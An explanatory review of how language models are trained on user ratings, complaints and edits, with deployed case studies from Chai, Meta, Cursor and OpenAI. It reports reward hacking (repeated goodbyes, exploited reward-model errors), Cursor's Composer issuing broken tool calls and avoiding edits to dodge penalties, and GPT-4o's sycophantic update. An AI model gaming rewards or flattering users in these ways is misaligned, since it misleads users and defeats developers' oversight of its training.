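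Performance improved when a reward model labelled all the bot's messages for training, instead of only the few that users had rated being used. With a reward model that had learned only from users' thumbs ratings, the replies scored 89.5%, with an F1 of 16.8. With one that had also learned from crowdworkers' labels and safety data, they scored 90.4%, with an F1 of 17.5. The bad messages added little to the score, since training only on those labelled good gave 90.3%, but F1 was lower without them, at 16.6. The 90.4% and 90.3% are probably too high, because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the replies.

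### Asking people to mark the passage

People can also mark the faulty passages themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked reasons from a list. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

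Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. An answer with four disliked passages produced a chain of five versions, and each neighbouring pair of versions became a preference pair with the later one as chosen. The researchers trained Llama on 1,303 such pairs from 277 answers. Human judges compared the resulting models' answers, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

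| Training | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Pairs of separate answers, ranked by annotators | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

Training Llama to imitate the final rewrites didn't help, so the contrast with its original answers seems to have been necessary. The step-by-step pairs did best, but their lead over pairs of original answers and final rewrites was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from fixing everything the annotators disliked, and the experiment doesn't show that isolating each fault added much. The human judges made only 263 comparisons, so their scores are imprecise, though an AI judge produced a similar ranking.

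Marking passages took annotators little extra time. They spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds when they only ranked them. Careful reading took up most of the time in both cases. A user who clicks one star does no such reading, so the extra effort of marking passages would feel much greater. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest letting users mark passages in answers to their own questions, but they haven't tested this.

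The marks also located the wrong words only roughly. They averaged nearly 80 words each, and annotators who read the same answer hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues see this disagreement as variety rather than error, since annotators didn't have to mark every fault. But a developer who penalised only the marked tokens would be following one annotator's choice of which faults to mark.

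The small differences between versions also caused trouble in training. Training on the step-by-step pairs with DPO sometimes made the model degenerate completely. The researchers got their best results on the rewritten pairs with APO-down, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed for cases where the chosen response is worse than what the model would write.

### Working out the credit automatically

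Most work on credit assignment in 2026 gets its rewards from programs that check answers, and estimates each token's share without human input. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with responses that receive several rewards, such as one for each requirement in an instruction. If training applies the sum of the rewards to every token, most of the credit a token gets comes from rewards unrelated to it. Assigning each reward only to the tokens relevant to it gave the best average results on three tasks with six models. A star rating is harder to divide this way, because the user has already combined accuracy, length and tone into one number.

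*VETTA* (2026) assigns a value to each of an agent's turns, then adjusts that value for individual tokens. In one successful run in a simulated household, the agent had to look at a book under a lamp. Its last turn had a value of 1.88, which the method raised to about 2.3 for the words "desklamp" and "1". In the turn where it picked up the book, "take" gained 0.18 and "from" lost 0.70, though it is hard to see why "from" should get less credit. The adjustments average zero over a turn, so a negative one means only that a word got less credit than the turn's average.

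Other methods compare the model's token probabilities with and without extra information, such as a user's complaint. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) uses a scoring guide as the extra information.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) comes closest to using reactions from users. When a conversation gets a single reward at the end, an agent's mistake and its later correction get the same credit. The paper's method adds separate credit for each stretch between two user messages, based on how the user reacts. The experiments used simulated users. The credit also covers everything the agent did in a stretch, so a six-paragraph answer about rice would still get one value.

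## Where can a better response come from?

A developer who knows that "two weeks" is the wrong part of the rice answer still needs the right number. A replacement response supplies it, and the model can then imitate that response or learn to prefer it to the low-rated one. The possible sources differ mainly in what they know about the fault:

| Source | What it knows about the fault | What it might provide for the rice answer |
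|---|---|---|
| The user's own edit | What the user wanted instead | "Two weeks" changed to "four days" in a shared meal plan |
| The user's written correction | What the user objected to, and sometimes the right answer | "No, it's three to four days" |
| A rewrite by another model | The complaint, plus whatever that model knows about rice | One line, with the right number if the model knows it |
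| New samples ranked by a reward model | What users liked and disliked in other answers | The highest-scoring of several new answers |

### The user's own edit

People have a strong reason to fix an assistant's output when they need it to work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relied on this at Tencent Cloud, where the CodeBuddy tool suggests code as programmers type. CodeBuddy has over 10,000 daily users, who each trigger about 273 requests a day.

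When the code-completion tool receives a request, it records the text before and after the cursor. It then tracks the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. The code left in the gap becomes the suggestion the tool should have made. Programmers often write far more than one suggestion could cover, so a language model cuts the code down to a piece a person could check in seconds. A separate step removes faulty code and passwords.

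The researchers trained a model with about 7 billion weights to imitate 50,000 of these examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company. The model also learned when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate by itself. But the share of all code that came from the tool rose too, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. The team kept improving its data pipeline during those months, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the edits alone.

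Echo trains only on the finished code and doesn't train the model to make the rejected suggestion less likely. The finished code can also be a poor example, since programmers sometimes settle for a quick workaround.

Chat logs contain few such edits because people usually copy an answer elsewhere before changing it. The rice user would also need to know the right number to make the edit, and a user who knew it would have had little reason to ask.

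### The user's written correction

Users more often object in their next message. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* sorts such objections into four kinds. For the rice answer, they might be:

- repeating the request: "I asked how many days"
- correcting the mistake: "No, it's three to four days"
- pointing out a mistake without correcting it: "That can't be right"
- expressing doubt: "Are you sure?"

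Only the correction contains a replacement. For the others, a model has to turn the objection into a better answer.

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to correct poor replies. They used fully labelled conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, but hid most of the labels to match real use more closely, since people rated only 5–6% of messages on BlenderBot 3's public website. They kept the labels on 7,768 replies, a fifth of the total, and 1,376 of these had a corrected version. They kept all the written comments.

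Their method, JUICER, has four steps:

1. Train a satisfaction classifier to recognise good and bad replies, and a corrector to turn a bad reply and the user's comment into a better reply.
2. Use the classifier to label the remaining replies.
3. Have the corrector write 60 new versions of each bad reply, and keep the version that the classifier scores highest. If the classifier rejects all 60, discard the example.
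4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the new versions.

A comment such as "You are talking nonsense!" contains little that the corrector can use. The researchers therefore used only the 62% of cases in which the comment resembled the bot's next reply. They took this as a sign that the bot had understood the comment. If the rice user had written "I only wanted the number of days", the corrector could have shortened the answer, but it would still have had to get the number right.

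Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained bots:

| Training | Good replies | Rating of the whole conversation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot 2) | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| The remaining human corrections | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER and DIRECTOR, which also uses the bad replies | 45.5% | 3.34 |

The last result is close to the 47.0% that Xu and colleagues reached with every label. The rewritten replies probably account for only part of the gain. On new topics, JUICER's F1 score was 18.5 with them and 17.9 without them.

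The experiment may also have revealed some of the corrections it was supposed to hide. When Xu and colleagues collected the data, their software inserted a crowdworker's corrected reply into the conversation as the bot's next message. JUICER's corrector was also trained on cases where a good reply followed a bad one, so unless the researchers removed the inserted messages, some of those good replies were the hidden corrections. Training on these cases raised the corrector's own F1 from 16.2 to 20.2.

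The classifier may be the weakest part in a real product. Its balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad replies equal weight, was 96% on the crowdworkers' conversations with the user's next message as input and 75% without it. On 923 replies from the public BlenderBot 3, those figures fell to 60% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The crowdworkers had to explain every bad reply, while members of the public often carry on or leave.

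### A stronger model that reads the complaint

A more capable model might know the fact that neither the user nor the assistant knew. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to turn complaints into preference pairs. GPT-4o checked each user message in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the answer. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations. Its dissatisfaction labels agreed moderately with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.50).

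The response just before the user's complaint becomes the rejected one. To produce the chosen response, GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, then answers the original prompt under instructions that include this summary and a reminder to be safe. This method produced 20,281 pairs.

If the rice user had complained about the length, the summary would list a preference for short answers. GPT-4o might then write "three to four days". The answer would be shorter because of the complaint, but the corrected number would come from GPT-4o's own knowledge, since the user never noticed the mistake.

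In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both responses, one with the summary in its instructions and one without it. Both were on-policy, but the pair no longer included the response the user had complained about. Small models also followed the summaries poorly. A judge told what the user wanted preferred the intended response in only about half of their pairs, compared with over 70% for GPT-4o. The researchers discarded the pairs that failed this check.

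They trained three small models to imitate the chosen responses and then used DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they took 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o write two answers to each and pick the better one. These pairs involved no user feedback. The table shows win rates in percent on two benchmarks with AI judges. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Pairs without user feedback | Pairs from complaints |
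|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Phi 3 | Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2 | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 |

Most of the improvement also appeared without user feedback, presumably because training on either dataset teaches the models to write like GPT-4o. When the models wrote their own pairs, complaints made a bigger difference in some cases. For example, Qwen 2 reached 36.1% on Arena-Hard with complaints and 29.2% without. The two datasets also have different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complaints.

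### New samples ranked by a reward model

The user in the rice example left one star and no message, so the developer has no complaint to guide a rewrite. The developer can instead sample several new answers from the current model, score them with a reward model trained on other users' ratings, and keep the highest-scoring one. JUICER's third step did this with its 60 candidates.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is right. In the earlier example, the model answers "three to four days" 15% of the time. The chance of getting that answer at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 48% for four samples and 93% for sixteen. If other users gave that answer five stars, the reward model may score it highest.

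But sampling more responses also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose it gives the wrong answer, "about ten days", the highest score because users found it convincing. If the assistant gives that answer 30% of the time, it is chosen 76% of the time with four samples and 99.7% of the time with sixteen.

A new answer is also harder to judge than one from the log, because no user has reacted to it yet. Without a user's reaction, JUICER's classifier was right 75% of the time on crowdworkers' conversations and 57% on public ones. Reward models can also pick up users' habits, such as favoring flattery, as Meta's models did.

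Using a language model as the judge may not solve this. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash chose between a revision that fixed a fault and one that didn't. The model was right 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, but 72.2% of the time when it needed the user's feedback to fix it. A model that doesn't know how long rice keeps will probably struggle both to answer the question and to rank the answers.

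### Learning from the reply without a rewrite

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* needs no rewrite, reward model or stronger model. The method, called self-distillation, trains a model to behave as it would if it had already read the user's reply. For each token yᵢ in the original response, it computes:

signal = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the prompt and o is the user's next message. To get the first term, the software adds that message to the prompt and tells the model to use it as guidance. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

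In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Token | Without the objection | With the objection | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| "," | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| "water" | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
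| "is" | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| "wet" | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| "." | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the reply should have ended. Training on a thumbs-down for the same reply would also have made the correct "YES" less likely.

The method also provides a replacement for the comma. At each position, training moves the model's probabilities towards those it has when the objection is in its context. With the objection in context, the model would most likely stop after "YES", so training raises the probability of stopping there.

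The replacement can only be as good as the model's understanding of the user's message. If the rice user wrote "No, it's three to four days", the model would probably find "two" less likely and "three" more likely. If the user only wrote "That's wrong", the model could shift to another wrong number, such as "ten". If the user wrongly insisted that rice keeps for a month, the model might learn that. The paper acknowledges that the method can't distinguish helpful feedback from malicious feedback.

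The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 of the conversations that WildFeedback draws on. These 14,000 conversations contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table gives scores in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
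| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, conversations with feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-distillation, conversations with feedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating the logged responses | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

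Most of the gains are small, and the smaller model's jump on AlpacaEval came with a loss in maths and coding. But the last row shows that the logged responses were poor examples to imitate. They came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Self-distillation still produced a useful training signal from them. Irrelevant messages also had little effect on the signal. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27 × 4?", the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

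The method also adapts quickly to one user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. This is useful for a personal assistant, but developers of a shared model would have to decide which complaints should change the answers other people get.

### Complaints that apply only to one user

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each message into parts before training on it. They use three labels:

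- **Fix** is something that every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a correct fact.
- **Spec** is an optional refinement, such as an analogy from the kitchen.
- **Null** gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

Suppose the rice user writes: "It's three to four days. I'm going camping, so what about a cool box? And write me a shopping list." The number of days is a Fix, advice on cool boxes is a Spec, and the shopping list is a Null.

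Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour. The model learns them by self-distillation, with a penalty for moving away from its usual token probabilities. Specs train a separate set of added weights, which process each draft answer and either leave it unchanged or prompt a refinement that seems to suit the request. Nulls have no effect on training.

Li and colleagues avoid full rewrites when learning Fixes, because a model that corrects one fact may also change the structure, level of detail or style. Training would then treat all of those changes as improvements. For the rice answer, a complaint about the number could also make future answers more formal.

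### Do complaints lead to better answers?

Researchers disagree about whether the content of a complaint is useful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this with real complaints from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people tried out and compared chatbots. For each case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a fresh answer from the user's original message alone and a rewrite from that message, the old answer and the complaint.

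On the LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the rewrite to the original response in only 19% of cases when given the original message alone. When also given the complaint, it still preferred the rewrite in only 48%.

The researchers then trained two models with 7 billion weights to imitate the new answers. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, with scores up to 10, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat conversations:

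| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on responses that users praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

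Rewrites gave the best scores on MT-Bench but did worse than fresh answers on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. With the LMSYS conversations, rewrites again did worse than fresh answers on WildBench, and they helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Mistral's large gains on WildBench probably reflect how much it had to learn from GPT-4o-mini, since fresh answers to random prompts helped it most.

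A rewrite may answer the complaint well but still be a bad answer to the original prompt. If the rice user replied "I meant in a restaurant kitchen", the rewrite would describe restaurant rules. Training would then teach the model to give those rules to anyone who asks about rice. The researchers suggest that this kind of guessing is especially harmful on WildBench, where the requests already state clearly what the user wants.

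*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* challenges this result and blames the AI judges. Its authors first removed complaints that reflected only personal taste, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. About 48% of the complaints remained. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the criticised answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the issue and, in a separate test, which of the two revisions was better:

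| Result on 1,000 real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Issues fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without the complaint | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge chose correctly when only the complaint led to a fix | 34% | 54% |

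The researchers attribute the judge's preferences to style, because models that revised without feedback spent more of their effort on tone and formatting.

They also tested 2,000 answers in which they had inserted errors, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition. When the judge compared the original answer with the damaged one, which differed in little else, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. When it compared two revisions by Gemini and only the one made with feedback had fixed the error, it chose the corrected revision 54.6% of the time. The judge could evidently detect many of these errors, but often missed them when the answers also differed in other ways.

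In this test, the researchers also varied how much detail the feedback gave. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised the share of errors fixed by about 9 percentage points for Gemini and by more than 30 for Qwen. Feedback that said only "Wrong.", which gives a model about as much information as a thumbs-down, raised it by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. But every answer in this test contained an error, whereas a real user may give a thumbs-down because the server was slow.

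The figures for real complaints are less reliable. When a person checked a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions about whether an issue was fixed, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Gemini also based each decision on whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours the revision that had access to it. In some of the cases where the judge seemed to choose wrongly, the issue may therefore never have been fixed.

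The two papers also tested different things. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used a rewriting model far stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs, which could avoid many of their mistakes without being told about them. A complaint should help more when it concerns a mistake the rewriting model would make itself, and Qwen did gain more from feedback than Gemini. The newer paper also kept only complaints that would apply to other users, while the older one trained on complaints of every kind.

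But the newer paper only revised existing answers and never trained a model on the results. It predicts that the benefit will carry over to training. The self-distillation results offer some support, since Qwen3-8B improved more when trained on conversations with feedback than on random ones. However, the difference was only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, which was also scored by an AI judge.

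## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user ratings?

Researchers usually test models trained on ratings with benchmarks, paid annotators or simulated users. A few companies have tested them on their own users in A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users get the new model, others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. Outsiders can rarely check the results, because the company keeps the data private.

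### Chatbots that keep people talking

People use the Chai app to chat with AI characters for fun. According to its developer, Chai Research, the app served over 70 million replies a day. Users regenerated about 20% of the replies, edited 3% and gave star ratings to 1%.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used this feedback to train reward models for Chai. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This filtered out disliked replies more often, but the chatbot was still as likely to generate them because its weights didn't change.

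The researchers gave each new user an assistant that used one of three reward models, or none, and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the group without a reward model. Retention is the share of users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
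| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Regenerating a reply is a way of rejecting it, so the second row suggests that a negative signal can be useful. Avoiding such replies hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. The 30.3% gain is relative, so if 10% of users had come back without the reward model, about 13% would come back with it.

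Star ratings helped less. Chai's scale runs from one to four stars, and 84.3% of ratings were four stars, while only 1.6% were one star. In a separate test, the researchers varied which ratings counted as bad:

| Replies that counted as bad | Conversation length |
|---|---|
| One star | +8.7% |
| One or two stars | +9.8% |
| One, two or three stars | +1.2% |

The last result is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding one- and two-star replies matters more than seeking four-star ones. The cut-off also matters, since counting mediocre replies as bad removed nearly all of the benefit. The weaker results for star ratings may partly reflect a lack of data. At Chai's rates, users would leave about 11,000 one-star ratings a day but regenerate 14 million replies.

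Other things besides the text also affected users' behaviour. When the researchers delayed every reply by two seconds, conversations became 6% shorter.

Conversation length and retention don't show whether the replies were good. If a reply counts as good whenever the user writes back, the rice answer would count as good even if the user wrote back to complain. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested signals of this kind on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot 3. They trained classifiers to predict how people would respond to a message, then used each classifier to choose among 20 candidate replies. As at Chai, the chatbot's weights stayed the same.

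Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the chatbot's ordinary ones. An AI model checked whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers on such questions more than 90% of the time. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
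|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user writes back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least five words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies that made people write back didn't improve quality and produced more provocative messages, while choosing replies that led to joyful messages halved the share of controversial replies. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version. The rise in unfriendly replies is therefore only about seven replies, so the increase in controversial replies is more convincing.

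Irvine and colleagues used nearly the same signal when they predicted whether a conversation would continue, but they didn't check for provocative replies, so some of Chai's longer conversations could be arguments.

### Reactions in Meta's products

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it to train a language model with 70 billion weights.

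They first compared hearts with thumbs by checking which users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in the share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. Thumbs-down ratings therefore somewhat predict whether users will return, although the correlation doesn't show that the bad replies drove them away.

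The researchers chose hearts because they had the strongest correlation, though only about 0.1% of replies got one. They trained the reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. All the others counted as negatives, including good answers from people who never use the heart. The reward model's predictions were still useful for comparing models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests.

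The language model also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Han and colleagues added the heart reward with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
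| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% figure is much less certain, since its margin of error puts it anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%. The researchers also treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true margins are probably wider.

Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

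But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. If the additional 2% of replies with "bye" got hearts at twice the average rate, they would add about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether training on users' reactions improves factual answers. Han and colleagues write that the model largely kept its helpfulness and safety, but a 16% fall in the helpfulness score seems large, even though such scores have no natural unit.

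Another team at Meta was more cautious in its work on the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*). The team trained classifiers to predict five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It kept only "continue" and "thumbs-up", which it found the most reliable.

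The language model wrote several replies to a prompt, and the team ranked them mainly with a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. Scores from the two classifiers played a smaller part in the ranking. The team then trained the language model to imitate the best reply. They decided against using the classifiers directly as rewards in reinforcement learning because the classifiers' biases, such as a preference for flattery, left them open to reward hacking.

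*CharacterFlywheel* reports week-long A/B tests of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and up to 19.4% in depth (how much active users do). These gains can't be credited to user signals, because the models learned mostly from annotators, who also rewrote poor replies, and the team added image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% when it first appeared.

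Version 12 was the exception. Breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on conversations with the public scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and now tries to keep the win rate on that model below 65%. Version 12 also used far too many emojis.

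The failure shows that a model can score unusually well on predicted approval while people use it less. It isn't evidence against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular, because those reward models learned from annotators' preferences.

The team also found that recent conversations make better training material. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions. Prompts from an old log of low ratings would have the same disadvantage, and the log would also contain responses that the current model may no longer give.

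### Penalising rejected code

Coding assistants have a more natural negative signal. Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these decisions. The model receives over 400 million requests a day and can also decide to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the reward:

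- an accepted suggestion gets +0.75
- a rejected suggestion gets −0.25
- showing nothing gets 0

If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. Expected reward is highest when the model makes a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on what the model could suggest next.

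For a rejected suggestion, Cursor flips the sign of the imitation loss and multiplies it by 0.25, which trains the model to make responses that users rejected less likely. Cursor avoids two of the problems with this kind of training. The responses are recent, because Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. The model can also show nothing, so probability taken from a rejected suggestion can safely move to that option, whereas a chat assistant trained against the answer "about two weeks" still has to write some answer.

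The company says that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion.

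Other tools use acceptance data without training the language model on it. Jackson and colleagues cite an analysis that found GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%.

Training the model itself gives it more ways to avoid a penalty. Cursor's agent, Composer, can edit files and run tools. In a March 2026 post, Cursor describes how Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the company had left attempts with broken calls out of its negative examples. The company fixed this by including them. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits, so the company changed the reward.

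Thumbs-up data caused the opposite problem at Meta, where predictors scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. In both cases, the reward depended on whether a question counted as a success, a failure or neither.

In Cursor's A/B tests, users kept 2.3% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. These gains are small, and the second depends on how Cursor identifies dissatisfied messages.

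Rejection labels contain errors too. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If the programmer was answering the phone, the suggestion would become a negative example regardless of its quality.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

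In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had looked good separately may have caused the problem together, by weakening the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

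A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether two-week-old rice is safe. The right answer is to throw it away, and 60% of users give that a thumbs-up. A reassuring answer, "fine if it smells all right", gets 85%. A developer adds a reward of 0.3 for accuracy to the approval rate:

- right answer: 0.3 + 0.60 = 0.90
- reassuring answer: 0 + 0.85 = 0.85

With the original weights, the right answer has the higher total, so training favours it. If the developer doubles the weight of approval, the totals become 1.50 for the right answer and 1.70 for the reassuring one, so training favours the reassuring answer even though the accuracy reward is unchanged.

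These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. It also hasn't reported results for a version of the model trained without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings either, so the model may have learned flattery from answers that people liked, or learned to avoid disagreement from answers that they disliked. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that this happened broadly.

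According to the account, OpenAI uses ratings in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses and training makes the ones with low rewards less likely. A thumbs-down on an old answer can therefore influence training without OpenAI using that answer as a negative example.

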